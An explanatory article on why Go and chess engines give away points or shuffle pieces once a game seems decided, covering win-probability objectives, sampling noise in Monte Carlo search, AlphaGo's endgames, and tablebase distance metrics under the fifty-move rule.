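# Strange moves by game engines when the result seems settled

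## What is a game engine trying to achieve, and when is a game settled?

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a game such as Go or chess. The best engines have outplayed the best humans for years, yet once one side is far ahead, they often make moves that look careless or pointless. In Go, the player with more points at the end wins. In a typical case, an engine leads by 2.5 points with about twenty moves left. It doesn't take points that an experienced amateur would, retreats where it could have held firm, and wins by half a point. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked (9 dan) professional, noticed this pattern in one version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go engine, and called it a "disturbing habit" in the American Go Association's *Redmond's AlphaGo-AlphaGo commentaries launched* (2017).

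A Go teacher would mark those moves as mistakes because better ones were available. But an engine that aims only to win loses nothing by them, since half a point wins the game just as 2.5 points do. These are slack moves, in which the leader gives up points or time without changing who wins. They can be hard for an observer to interpret, because an engine with poor endgame skills could play the same moves. In 2016 a forum user concluded from the games of another Go engine, Zen, that its endgame was very weak. lightvector suggested in reply, in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, that Zen might only have been giving up points it did not need.

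### Scoring in Go and chess

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, starting with Black. The standard grid is 19 by 19. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them by filling the last empty point next to their group. Play stops when both players pass or one resigns. Under Chinese rules, which most Go programs follow in some variant, each side then counts its stones on the board plus the empty points they enclose. The score margin is the difference between the two totals.

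Black moves first in Go, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, by Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, gives an example on a 7-by-7 board where Black has 21 points and White has 28. A komi of 5.5 raises White's score to 33.5, so White wins by 12.5. The half point rules out ties. Komi can also decide a game. In May 2017 AlphaGo, playing White with a komi of 7.5, beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, by half a point, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), so Ke Jie was seven points ahead before komi was added.

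Handicap stones even out a difference in strength. The weaker player takes Black and makes several moves before White's first. An engine that gives a handicap therefore starts the game behind, sometimes far behind.

Chess has no margin of victory. A game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and checkmate with an extra pawn counts as much as checkmate with an extra queen. When a Go player gives something away without changing the winner, an observer can count the points, but in chess the observer has to use substitutes, such as the pieces left on the board or the number of moves to mate. A chess player who is winning can also spoil the win without losing, by letting the game become a draw.

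### From simulated games to a win probability

No engine can search every possible game of Go to its end. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives figures of about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns per game. For chess, it gives about 35 legal moves per turn and about 80 turns.

Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, takes samples instead. The program keeps a tree of positions, with the current position at the root, and repeats four steps until its time runs out. It walks down the tree, picking a move at each position. When it reaches a move it has not yet tried, it adds the resulting position to the tree. From there it runs a playout, a single simulated continuation to the end of the game, with quick and partly random moves for both sides. Finally, it updates the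 count of wins and visits at every position along the path.

The rule for picking a move on the way down has to balance two needs: looking harder at moves that have done well, and checking moves that have had few trials. In the classic version each move receives the score

w/n + √(log N / n)

where n is the number of simulations that tried the move, w is how many of them ended in a win, and N is the number that passed through the position. Suppose one move has won 40 of 60 simulations and another has won 6 of 10. The scores come to about 0.93 and 1.25, so the next simulation goes to the second move, although its record is slightly worse. As trials accumulate the square-root term shrinks, and the win rate takes over. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most simulations. Its share of wins is the engine's win probability, a number from 0 to 1.

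Quick playouts are noisy because they are full of blunders. AlphaGo added a value network, a neural network that predicts the result directly from a position. DeepMind trained it to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each taken from a different game that the program's move-choosing network played against itself. During search, AlphaGo rated each new position by averaging the value network's prediction and the result of one playout, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. It resigned when its best move fell below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning. *SAI*, by Morandin, Amato and colleagues, explains that Leela Zero, a later open-source engine, uses no playouts and averages its network's predictions over the search tree.

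### Why programmers reward the win

Early tree-search programs counted points. Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* describes Crazy Stone, a 2006 program that valued each simulated game by its final score. The method worked well enough for Crazy Stone to win a computer tournament on the small 9-by-9 board. But the strongest programs switched to giving every win the same reward, regardless of margin.

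The reason lies in what an average does to rare, extreme results. Take a player with a choice between two moves:

| Move | Possible results | Average score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Wins by 0.5 (90%), loses by 1.5 (10%) | +0.3 | 90% |
| Wild | Wins by 40.5 (20%), loses by 5.5 (80%) | +3.7 | 20% |

A program that maximises its average score plays the wild move and loses four games in five, while one that maximises its chance of winning plays the quiet move. Morandin and colleagues argue more generally that averaging scores makes an engine play worse, because an unlikely huge win can outweigh a likely win by half a point. They support this with reasoning and earlier work that found scores a less robust signal, rather than a test of their own. Noisy playouts add to the problem. One blunder in a simulated game can lose a large group of stones and swing the score by dozens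 of points, but with a win-or-loss reward it can at most change the result of that one game.

The drawback of rewarding only the win is that a narrow win and a crushing one earn the same reward. AlphaGo compares only chances of winning, so points matter only as far as they change those chances. People sometimes explain its style by saying that it would take a 90% chance of winning by 1 point over an 80% chance of winning by 10. Irpan (2016), writing during AlphaGo's match against the Korean champion Lee Sedol, objected that this gives the margins a role they do not have, since the program compares only the 90% and the 80%.

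### When a position counts as settled

How far points change the chance of winning depends on how much of the game is left. Morandin and colleagues model the link with an S-shaped curve. If L is the expected final lead, with komi included, then

win probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−βL))

where β measures how firmly the score is fixed. On a full-size board β can range from about 0.01 at the start, for very weak players, to about 10 at the very end. With β at 0.1, a lead of 2.5 points gives a win probability of 56%, and a lead of 0.5 gives 51%. With β at 10, the larger lead is worth practically 100% and the smaller one still more than 99%. The same two points cost five percentage points in the open position and less than one in the closed one.

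A position is settled when the engine rates it as almost surely won or lost. That rating may be wrong, and it is a poor guide to the size of the lead. *Challenge Match*, the European champion Fan Hui's commentary on AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, reports that AlphaGo's win probability in the fifth game was 92% by move 144, although the gap in points was small. Lee played on until move 280 and then resigned.

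Strong human players can also think a game is decided when the engine rates it as close. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan and two leading professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, went through a game that the program played against itself. At one stage they declared the game totally one-sided in White's favour, while AlphaGo gave White a 51.5% chance of winning. By move 106 AlphaGo gave Black a 56% chance, but White eventually won. An observer who wants to know whether the engine was playing in a settled position needs the engine's own estimate, because even a professional can't reliably infer it from the board.

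### The true value and the estimate

The true value of a position is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. In principle, working backwards from finished games gives this value. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. Databases called tablebases store the answers for chess positions with few pieces. The calculation is far too large for a full game of Go or chess.

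When komi includes a half point, the true value of a Go position is either a win or a loss, so a rating of 70% can't be its true value. The rating estimates how often the engine would win, given that the players it simulates make mistakes and it hasn't solved the position. Chess ratings are harder to interpret because games can also be drawn. If an engine reports only an average result of one half, the position may be a clear draw or a sharp fight that either side could win.

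Silver and colleagues wanted AlphaGo's value network to estimate a position's true value, meaning the result under perfect play. Instead, they trained it to approximate the average result when their best move-choosing network played both sides. Errors can enter in two ways, since the players in the training games make mistakes and the value network mispredicts the outcomes. Search corrects some of these errors. A standard Monte Carlo tree search converges on the true value with unlimited simulations, but a real engine has to move long before that.

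An engine's estimate of its chances can be far from the true result. Course notes from the University of Alberta show a position in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. After 17,500 simulations, the engine MoHex gave White a win probability of 0.53 and recommended a move, although every White move in that position loses. The notes attribute such errors to games in which the winner often has only a narrow line of correct moves, which randomised simulation tends to miss.

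A steady win estimate therefore does not show that a suspicious move was sound. In the fifth game against Lee, AlphaGo made an exchange at move 58 that left a group of its own stones dead, and spectators feared a blunder. Fan checked the data and found that AlphaGo's estimated win probability had barely changed, which ruled out the kind of confusion that had lost it the previous game. But an estimate can be wrong by the same amount before and after a move, and Fan still thought that AlphaGo might have missed a chance to finish the game there.

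### Two standards of error

A move can be a real error in two ways. It can worsen the true value of the position, turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Or it can lower the chance of a better result against the actual opponent.

The true-value standard is stricter and cleaner. The University of Alberta's *2024 Evaluating Engines Endgame* (2024) gives chess endings in which it clearly applies. In one, one queen move wins and another only draws. The engine's first guess favours the drawing move, but a short search corrects this. In a harder ending, two king moves win and a third only draws. Both the first guess and a small search favour the drawing move, and the engine needs about 12,000 simulations to switch. If stopped earlier, it would play the drawing move and lose half a point, which its objective could not justify.

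This standard can't distinguish between moves in a lost position, because every legal move leaves the position lost. Yet some of those moves are clearly better than others. A chess player who is a rook down can trade into an ending that any club-level opponent would win, or keep the position complicated and hope for a mistake. If keeping it complicated saves the game one time in seven and trading almost never does, trading is an error by the practical standard. It is also an error for the player who is ahead to choose a win that requires twenty exact moves over an easy one.

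Engines do not usually calculate this second quantity. Couëtoux and colleagues observe that an ideal search would weight each reply by the probability that the actual opponent would choose it, but this would take nearly unlimited computing and perfect knowledge of that opponent's preferences. Programs assume strong replies instead. Irpan describes AlphaGo as rating moves with only itself as the opponent. An engine can therefore maximise its own win probability and still make practical errors against a human. The standards can also conflict. A risky sacrifice may turn a draw into a loss against perfect play but win more often against a nervous amateur.

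Losing points does not by itself make a move a mistake under either standard, though it is stronger evidence of one when the game is still open. In the self-play game that the two professionals misjudged, White's move 126 gave up territory for no visible return while AlphaGo's rating was still close to even. Fan called it a mistake, and White's eventual win does not refute that, since Black may have erred later. There is less reason to fault the engine that let its lead shrink from 2.5 points to half a point. It kept the win, so its moves pass the true-value standard. Whether they pass the practical standard depends on how well the engine had read the remaining moves. Irpan points out that a human whose count may be off by two points wants the larger lead as a cushion. An engine with the same uncertainty would need it too.

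## Why does a Go engine give points away when it is far ahead?

An engine may play a slack move for any of three reasons. Several moves may tie exactly under its objective, so nothing in the objective favors the one that keeps the points. The engine may give up points to remove a risk. Or the move that keeps the points may be slightly better, but by too little for the engine to detect given the errors in its estimates. These cases can look identical on the board. Choosing any of the tied moves does no harm, and giving up points for safety is good play, but an engine that misses small differences will also miss them when its lead is less secure than it estimates.

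### Ties

When an engine leads by 2.5 points and has searched every remaining sequence to the end, it rates all the winning moves equally and has to choose among them on some other basis. On a mailing list for Go programmers, Stefan called this situation "coin toss country", where many moves have almost identical win rates and the engine's play looks random.

The simplest programs choose at random among moves with equal values. Engines built on AlphaGo's design choose less randomly. Their move-choosing network gives each legal move a prior, the probability it assigns to that move before any search. During the search, a move with few visits receives a bonus, which is larger if its prior is high. If all the values are equal, only the bonus matters, so the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the priors, and the engine plays the move with the highest prior. If the engine learned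 from its own games and was rewarded only for winning, nothing in its training favoured moves that keep points the engine doesn't need to win.

Ties between moves can also produce half-point wins. Against an opponent who answers correctly, the best endgame move preserves the lead and any worse move shrinks it, so the lead can shrink but not grow. It stops shrinking at half a point, because a move that gave up more would lose the game and no longer tie with the others. Under Chinese rules the players normally divide all 361 intersections between them, so losing a single intersection to the opponent cuts the lead by two points, for example from 2.5 to 0.5.

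### Trading points for safety

An engine that maximises its win probability should consolidate, which means giving up points whenever this makes losing less likely. Suppose it leads by 8.5 points but has one weak group of stones. If it defends the group, it gives up four points but ends the fighting and is certain to win by 4.5. If it plays elsewhere, it keeps the four points but has a 5% chance of losing 15 points, and the game, to an attack. The engine should defend, as a careful human would.

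VentureBeat quotes Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, as explaining AlphaGo's half-point win over Ke Jie by saying that the program takes the "most certain path to victory, with less risk". Fan's commentary on the fifth game against Lee Sedol contains a likely example. At move 90, AlphaGo's estimated win probability was 84%. Lee then threatened AlphaGo's territory in the centre, and AlphaGo did not try to protect it. After some exchanges at the bottom of the board, it played a solid one-space jump at move 100. By move 106 its estimated win probability was 86%, so the quiet approach had not lowered it.

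An engine that gives up points to consolidate its lead should rate the move it plays above the move that keeps the points, whereas an engine that gives them up because the moves tie should rate both the same.

### When noise hides the better move

Even when the ratings should differ, the engine may be unable to measure the difference. The S-shaped curve that links the expected lead to the win probability shows why. The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. If p is the win probability and β measures how firmly the score is fixed, a small gain of δ points raises p by about

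βδ · p(1 − p)

An engine that relies on playouts has to detect this gain through sampling noise. Suppose it gives each of two moves n independent playouts. The random error in the difference between their win rates is typically about

√(2p(1 − p) / n)

As p approaches 1, both quantities shrink, but the gain shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p) and the noise only in proportion to its square root. The gain divided by the noise is

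βδ · √(n · p(1 − p) / 2)

To keep this ratio constant, the number of playouts n has to grow in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)). Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99, detecting the same gain in points takes about 25 times as many playouts at p = 0.99.

The table works this out for two moves that differ by two points, with β at 0.1 and 1,000 playouts for each move.

| Win probability | Gain from two points (percentage points) | Typical noise (percentage points) | Chance of preferring the worse move | Playouts needed, relative to an even game |
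|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 9% | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% | 25 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 44% | 250 |

In an even game the engine almost always finds the better move. At a win probability of 0.99 it picks the worse move one time in three, and at 0.999 it does little better than chance. These figures depend on β and assume that playouts are shared equally between moves, which a real tree search doesn't do. The formula is symmetric, so an engine with a win probability of 0.01 makes the wrong choice as often as one at 0.99.

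Baudiš (2011), who programmed the strong playout-era Go engine Pachi, reached the same diagnosis from experience. *MCTS with Information Sharing* attributes Pachi's poor choices in lopsided games to a "low signal-to-noise ratio". When a game is almost won, a move that safely adds points has only a slightly higher expected win rate than a move that does nothing, because so many of the error-filled playouts end in a win either way.

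### A race simple enough to check by hand

Go is too complicated to show this effect in isolation, so Althöfer (2008) invented a trivial game called Double Step Race in *On the Laziness of Monte-Carlo Game Tree Search in Non-tight Situations*. Black and White each have one stone, in separate lanes. On each turn a player moves their stone forward one or two squares. Black goes first, and the first to reach the end of their lane wins. The stones can't block or capture each other. In the version called 6-vs-10, Black has six squares to cover and White has ten.

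Moving two squares is always at least as good as moving one. Black then needs three turns to cover six squares. White also needs three turns to cover five or six, but Black moves first, so Black has a forced win whenever White's distance is five or more.

Althöfer had a very basic program play both sides. For each of the two possible moves it played n random games to the end, and then it chose the move that had won more often. It built no search tree. Althöfer tried values of n from 1 to 64 and ran 10,000 games for each combination of race and n. The measure of laziness was how often Black began with a single step. These are the results for 32 random games per move:

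| Race | Winner with best play | Games with a lazy first step | Games Black won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-vs-3 | White | 642 | 0 |
| 6-vs-4 | White | 118 | 40 |
| 6-vs-5 | Black | 64 | 9,936 |
| 6-vs-6 | Black | 86 | 9,875 |
| 6-vs-7 | Black | 250 | 10,000 |
| 6-vs-8 | Black | 1,334 | 10,000 |
| 6-vs-9 | Black | 3,395 | 10,000 |
| 6-vs-10 | Black | 4,687 | 10,000 |

Laziness was least common in the closest race that Black could win, and became more common as the race grew more lopsided in either direction. In 6-vs-10, Black began with the worse move in almost half the games and still won all of them.

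In 6-vs-10, a double step leaves Black with four squares to go and at least four more turns before White can finish. Black then wins however it moves, so the double step wins 100% of the random games. After a single step, Black loses only if its next four moves are all single steps and White's five moves are all double steps. The chance of this in a random game is 1/16 × 1/32, or 1 in 512, so the single step wins 99.8% of the time.

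A sample of 32 random games will usually miss that difference. About 94% of the time, the single step wins all 32 of its games and ties with the double step. *Game Self-Play with Pure Monte-Carlo* (Althöfer, 2010) notes that the program breaks ties with a fair coin flip. The single step should therefore appear in about 47% of games, or 4,700 in 10,000, which is close to the 4,687 in the table.

In 6-vs-5, the double step wins 57% of the random games and the single step wins 28%, so 32 games per move are nearly always enough to rank the double step higher. Black began with a single step in only 64 games, and it lost 64 games in total. These were almost certainly the same games, because a single step in this race gives White a forced win, though the published totals don't match first steps to results game by game.

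Doubling the random games to 64 per move removed all the lazy first steps from 6-vs-5, but only reduced them from 4,687 to 4,453 in 6-vs-10. By the same calculation as before, bringing them down to one game in a hundred would take about 2,000 random games per move.

6-vs-6 is an exception to the pattern so far, in which lazy moves were common where they did no harm and rare where they lost. White starts one square further back than in 6-vs-5, yet with 32 random games per move Black lost 125 games instead of 64. Black also did worse in 6-vs-6 with 8, 16 and 64 random games per move. The extra square doesn't give Black a spare turn, because White can still finish in three. It does make the random games look better for Black, and Black took lazy first steps more often, although each one still gave White a forced win.

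In these races, as Althöfer notes, the program's choice converges on the best move as the number of random games grows, so its laziness comes entirely from having too few samples. Go engines use a search tree and better playouts, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same thing happens in Go. Althöfer quotes Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote on the Go programmers' mailing list that he was increasingly convinced the effect was real and made engines weaker. As a remedy, Althöfer suggested dynamic komi, an imaginary change to the score that makes the search treat a lopsided game as close. In a later note, he praised Baudiš's account of the signal-to-noise problem as a concise description of what goes wrong.

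### From playouts to value networks

The factor of 25 applies to independent random samples, which a value network doesn't produce. The network gives the same number every time it evaluates the same position, so repeating the evaluation doesn't reduce the error. Its errors come from what it learned in training. A search averages the network's output over many positions, but these positions are similar, so the network may make the same error on all of them.

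In the 2017 forum debate *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, Spight and Novack discussed how far to trust an engine's estimate of its chance of winning. lightvector, who later wrote the Go engine KataGo, replied that with millions of playouts, sampling error hardly matters compared with bias. lightvector compared a value network's estimate to the chance of winning if both sides were decent amateurs playing fast games while drunk. More search would make the estimate more stable, but it still wouldn't be the chance of winning the actual game.

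When an engine maximises its win probability p, each extra point adds less to p as p approaches 1. Whether the engine can still rank moves well depends on the kind of error its network makes. If the network miscounts the score by a fixed number of points, its error in p shrinks along with the value of a point, in proportion to p(1 − p), and the engine ranks moves as well with a large lead as in an even game. If the error in p instead stays at half a percentage point, it hardly matters when two moves differ by five percentage points, but it is larger than the whole difference when they differ by 0.2 percentage points. Extra playouts would do little to help.

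Errors can also cancel out when the engine compares moves. Two endgame moves often lead to almost the same board, so if the network's estimate is wrong about a group in a distant corner, it is wrong by the same amount after both moves. The estimated difference between the moves may then be much more accurate than either estimate alone.

Sampling noise does return during training, because the network learns from games that each end in a win or a loss. It needs very many examples to learn that one kind of position wins 99.2% of the time and another 99.0%. Morandin and colleagues compare the problem to the "vanishing gradient" in neural network training, where the signal a network should learn from becomes too weak to have much effect. They conclude that an engine can't use win rates close to 0 or 1 to tell the best moves from inferior ones.

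### AlphaGo's endgames

Redmond's complaint about shrinking leads was about Master, the version of AlphaGo that beat top professionals in a series of online games around the start of 2017. In his account for the American Go Association, Master had an early advantage in almost every game and was impressive at simplifying complicated positions. Redmond was still reviewing AlphaGo's games against itself three years later. American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2020) quotes a preview of one of these games, in which two large groups nearly die and the game ends with "a half point difference of course".

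The first game against Ke Jie, which lasted 289 moves, gave the public its clearest view of the pattern. Headlines called the result narrow, but according to the American Go E-Journal, Redmond thought AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early on, and the Go programmer Anders Kierulf didn't think Ke Jie had ever had a real chance. The match against Lee Sedol couldn't have shown a narrow margin, VentureBeat points out, because every game ended in resignation before counting.

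A half-point result is weak evidence that an engine gave points away. Equally strong players will have some very close games even if neither wastes a point, and AlphaGo is equally matched when it plays itself. Better evidence is a lead that shrinks while the outcome stays the same, or a specific move that was worth fewer points than another available move. Morandin and colleagues cite moves 210 and 214 of one published AlphaGo game, and say that many of the published games that did not end in resignation contain similar moves.

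Spight gives a more precise case from the fifth game against Lee. At move 264 AlphaGo chose an endgame move worth 1 point over a similar one worth 1.25. Spight called this a misstep rather than a mistake, because it didn't lose the game and may not even have lost a point. He also expected that if the result had depended on the choice, any strong program would have picked the larger move so late in the game. The most likely explanation is therefore that AlphaGo rated the two moves equally. But the larger move may be at least as good whatever the rest of the board looks like, and choosing the smaller one could have lost a different game.

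Consolidation can explain giving up points only when there is a danger to remove. With twenty small moves left and no group at risk, the move that keeps the points is often just as safe as the one that gives them up. Search engines are at their strongest in the endgame and AlphaGo went on to win, but that doesn't mean the points it gave up made the win safer. The other explanations also fit the win, because choosing between tied moves never loses the game, and choices distorted by noise rarely do when the lead is large.

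A strong human player with a large lead consolidates by strengthening weak positions, closing the last openings for an attack and avoiding complications. The playout engines that Baudiš describes did nearly the opposite. They made moves that added almost nothing to the safety of their stones, and carelessly entered sequences in which a mistake could do serious damage. The signal-to-noise explanation fits this behavior much better than a preference for safety does.

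Morandin and colleagues measured slack play in a neural network engine. Since AlphaGo was not publicly available, they used a strong version of Leela Zero on a 9-by-9 board. It played 200 games against a much weaker network and won them all. Two strong amateurs reviewed a random sample of 20 games without knowing which engine had won, and found inferior moves by the winner in nine of those games.

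Results from SAI, the same team's own engine, weaken one defence of consolidation, that Leela Zero won every game because it played so cautiously. SAI can choose its moves as if a won game were closer than it is, which gives it a reason to collect points. Playing White against the same weak opponent, three strong SAI networks won 97.2% of their games on the normal setting, by an average of 7.5 points. On a setting that gave some weight to extra points, they won 96.5%, by about nine points more. With 600 games on each setting, chance could easily produce that small a drop in wins. SAI therefore gained little or no safety by giving up those nine points on its normal setting.

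At the most extreme setting, SAI gained almost 24 points over its normal margin, but its win rate fell to 80.8%. So the engine can gain some points safely, but beyond that, playing for more points makes it more likely to lose. Consolidation is a good explanation for AlphaGo's solid jump at move 100 against Lee, when much of the board was still open. When a lead shrinks over the last twenty moves, a tie between moves in estimated win probability is a more likely explanation.

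The two sides of the 2017 debate were closer than they first seemed. Spight objected that people were treating AlphaGo's silly-looking endgame moves as optimal when they knew only that the moves scored well by the engine's own measure. lightvector agreed that engines make practical mistakes when they give up points without having read the game to its end. But such moves lost games only when the engine had also misjudged another part of the board, so programmers gained more by improving its judgement than by fixing its endgame play. Redmond saw a possible example in a game between Master and AlphaGo Zero, a later version. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017) quotes Redmond's impression that Master was "closing up shop" as if it were winning, and suspicion that it had misread a sequence of 60 moves.

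Some later engines also take the size of a win into account. lightvector explains in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?* that KataGo maximises a combination of two terms, one for winning or losing and one for the score. When two moves are equally certain to win, the score term favours the one that keeps more points.

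## Why do chess engines wander in positions they have already won?

A chess engine that picks at random among winning moves may never finish the game, because its pieces can move back and forth indefinitely. Chess players call this back-and-forth movement shuffling. A Go engine that picks the same way still finishes, because the board fills up as the players place stones. Chess isn't scored by points, so an engine that is ahead wastes moves and sometimes material instead of points.

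Wandering in a won position is riskier in chess than slack play is in Go because chess has two drawing rules. A player can claim a draw if the same position occurs three times, or if both sides have made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. An engine that shuffles its pieces for long enough can turn a win into a draw without making any move that looks like a blunder.

### A strong program that struggled to finish

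In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues built a chess program that played at grandmaster level against humans but sometimes failed to turn overwhelming advantages into wins. Unlike most engines, it doesn't search ahead. The team took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, rate every legal move in every position. They trained transformers, a type of neural network, to predict these 15 billion ratings. The program predicts a win percentage for each legal move and plays the move with the highest.

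Stockfish gives most ratings in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The team converted a rating of c centipawns with a standard formula from Lichess:

win percentage = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of an advantage in pawns. The team converted all of these reports to 100%, so a mate in 3 and a mate in 5 received the same label. The team also sorted the percentages into 128 equal bins. The top bin covers everything above about 99.2%, which by the formula includes any advantage of more than about 13 pawns.

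In one game, the smallest network played White against a strong amateur. A knight check on h6 would have forced mate in 3, but the program played a knight check on d6 that forced mate in 5. The program has no record of its earlier moves and doesn't look ahead, so it can start one mating plan, switch to another, and be no closer to mate than before. Ruoss and colleagues warn that it might draw or even lose such games, because small chances of a mistake accumulate as the game goes on.

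Draws were also more likely because the program is given only the current position, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time. The team added a check that sets a move's win percentage to 50% if it would complete a threefold repetition. The check covers only one move ahead, so an opponent could still force a repetition later.

To stop the wandering, the team let Stockfish choose some of the moves. If the program's top five moves all have a predicted win percentage above 99%, and Stockfish confirms this, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks first. Stockfish can tell a mate in 3 from a mate in 5, so it keeps to one plan from move to move. The network still hasn't learned to finish won games. Stockfish also isn't used when only two or three moves win, although the network could switch between plans then too.

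Ruoss and colleagues' largest network reached a rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. They offer three possible reasons for the gap. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, so the network has to finish the win. The ratings of humans and programs may also not be comparable, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. The ratings alone can't show how much of the gap comes from poor finishing.

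### How small risks add up

If an engine has a chance ε of spoiling the win on each move, its chance of doing so at least once in n moves is

1 − (1 − ε)^n

| Chance of a slip per move | Over 5 moves | Over 20 moves | Over 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |

If an engine has a 0.1% chance of spoiling a win on each move, it spoils about one win in 200 when it mates in five moves. If it wanders for 100 moves first, it spoils almost one in ten.

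The calculation assumes that the risk is the same on every move, but in practice it varies a lot. When nearly every legal move wins, a slip is very unlikely, but a careless queen move against a lone king can produce stalemate, an immediate draw in which the player to move has no legal move and is not in check. A program that doesn't search ahead has a higher risk per move than an engine that checks each move many turns ahead.

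The 100% labels were correct for the position, since a forced mate wins against any defence, but they did not include the chance that the network would make a mistake while playing it out. For a player with a 0.1% chance of a slip per move, a mate in 3 is worth 99.7% and a mate in 5 is worth 99.5%. Even if the team had used these values as labels, both would have fallen into the top bin.

The meaning of other ratings also depends on the players' strength. The Lichess formula, based on human games, converts a three-pawn advantage to a win percentage of 75%. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) puts the same Stockfish rating at over 99%. However, Stockfish's rating can be badly wrong when the defender has a fortress, a setup that the attacker can't break through.

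### What tablebases measure

Once few enough pieces remain, a tablebase can remove the risk of a mistake because it gives the true value of every move. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced free tables for all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. The seven-piece tables alone cover about 424 trillion positions. Lichess' *Op1* describes a later set covering many of the eight-piece positions that arise in practice.

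Knowing which moves win isn't enough to finish a game, because an engine could choose a different winning move each time and shuffle until the game is drawn. Tablebases therefore also store a distance, and there are two main kinds:

- **Distance to mate** is the number of moves until checkmate if the winner hurries and the loser delays.
- **Distance to zeroing** is the number of moves until the next capture, pawn move or checkmate. The name refers to the fifty-move count, which goes back to zero after every capture or pawn move.

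The Syzygy tables use distance to zeroing because the fastest route to mate can break the fifty-move rule. Suppose the fastest mate takes 60 moves without a capture or a pawn move, while a slower route captures a pawn on move 30. An engine that follows distance to mate lets the opponent claim a draw after fifty moves, whereas one that follows distance to zeroing takes the pawn and restarts the count. Each reset chosen from the tables leaves a position that is still won. Because a game can contain only a limited number of captures and pawn moves, repeating this must eventually lead to mate.

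Some theoretical wins take too long under the fifty-move rule. revoof mentions a seven-piece position in which Black can hold out for 517 moves per side before White makes a winning capture. In a real game, Black would claim a draw long before that.

### Giving away a queen in a won ending

Following distance to zeroing can produce very strange moves. *DTM50* (Schüle and Nordlandia, 2019) discusses a position in which White has a king on a6, a queen on d2 and knights on a1 and h4. Black has a king on c8 and a pawn on h5, which the knight on h4 blocks.

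White can mate in two moves. The white king goes to b6, Black must play king to b8, and the queen mates on d8. But the move with the shortest distance to zeroing is an immediate queen check on d8, where the queen is unprotected and Black must capture it, because Black's capture resets the count just as a capture by White would.

| White's first move | Half-moves until the next capture, pawn move or mate | Move on which White mates |
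|---|---|---|
| King to b6 | 2 | 2 |
| Queen to d8, check | 1 | 85 |

After the capture, White has two knights against a pawn, which is still a win here but a notoriously difficult one. Two knights can't force mate against a lone king, so White has to leave Black's pawn on the board until the end. The 85-move figure comes from an account that Nordlandia quotes. According to that account, Houdini 4, one of the strongest engines of its time, played the queen check when it used the Syzygy tables.

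The position is still won after the queen check, so the check is not an error by the true-value standard. It only delays the win for an engine that follows the tables to the end, but it would be a terrible practical error for a human without tables.

The queen check is the only winning move if 98 half-moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. The king move and Black's reply would bring the count to 100, so Black could claim a draw before White mates. The queen check forces Black to capture on the hundredth half-move, which resets the count. An observer who sees the board but not the count can't tell whether White sacrificed the queen needlessly or found the only way to win.

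Schüle notes that a distance-to-mate table that respects the fifty-move rule would give up the queen only when the count is that high. Nordlandia relays the objection that a table built for one value of the count can give the wrong move at another. A complete table would have to cover every value, which would make it much larger.

In the forum thread *Problem with Syzygy tablebase*, a programmer describes an engine with the same habit. When it had both a queen and a rook, it sometimes gave up the queen to win with king and rook against king. In another ending it sacrificed its rook for a slower win by promoting a pawn, although a quiet pawn move would have allowed mate on the next turn. The engine consulted the tables before its search and chose moves by distance to zeroing alone. A better method is to use the tables to rule out moves that spoil the win and let the search choose among the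 rest.

Sometimes an engine seems to wander because the fifty-move rule has already made it impossible to force a win. *Cursed win at TCEC*, by syzygy, discusses a game from the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in which one side had a theoretical win. The defending engine used its tablebases to find moves that delayed mate beyond the fifty-move limit, so the game was certain to end in a draw. Chess programmers call this a cursed win, a position that is theoretically won but drawn under the fifty-move rule, however well the leading side plays.

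### Giving engines a reason to finish

Many engines prefer faster mates because they give a forced mate a very high score and subtract the number of half-moves it takes. If the starting score is 10,000, a mate in 3 takes five half-moves and scores 9,995, while a mate in 5 takes nine and scores 9,991. An engine that maximises this score chooses the shorter mate and gets closer to it with every move.

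This works only once the search has found a mate, and the first one it finds may be far from the shortest. In the same thread as the queen example, another user posted Stockfish 10's analysis of a pawn ending. After 34 seconds it rated White 153 pawns ahead but had not found a mate. Nine seconds later it had found a mate within 56 moves. It found one within 41 after six minutes and one in 32 after 19 minutes. With only a few seconds per move, an engine could win such an ending by a roundabout route because it hasn't found a better one. Until Stockfish finds a mate, its search still favors progress to some extent, since winning material or promoting a pawn usually raises its rating of the position.

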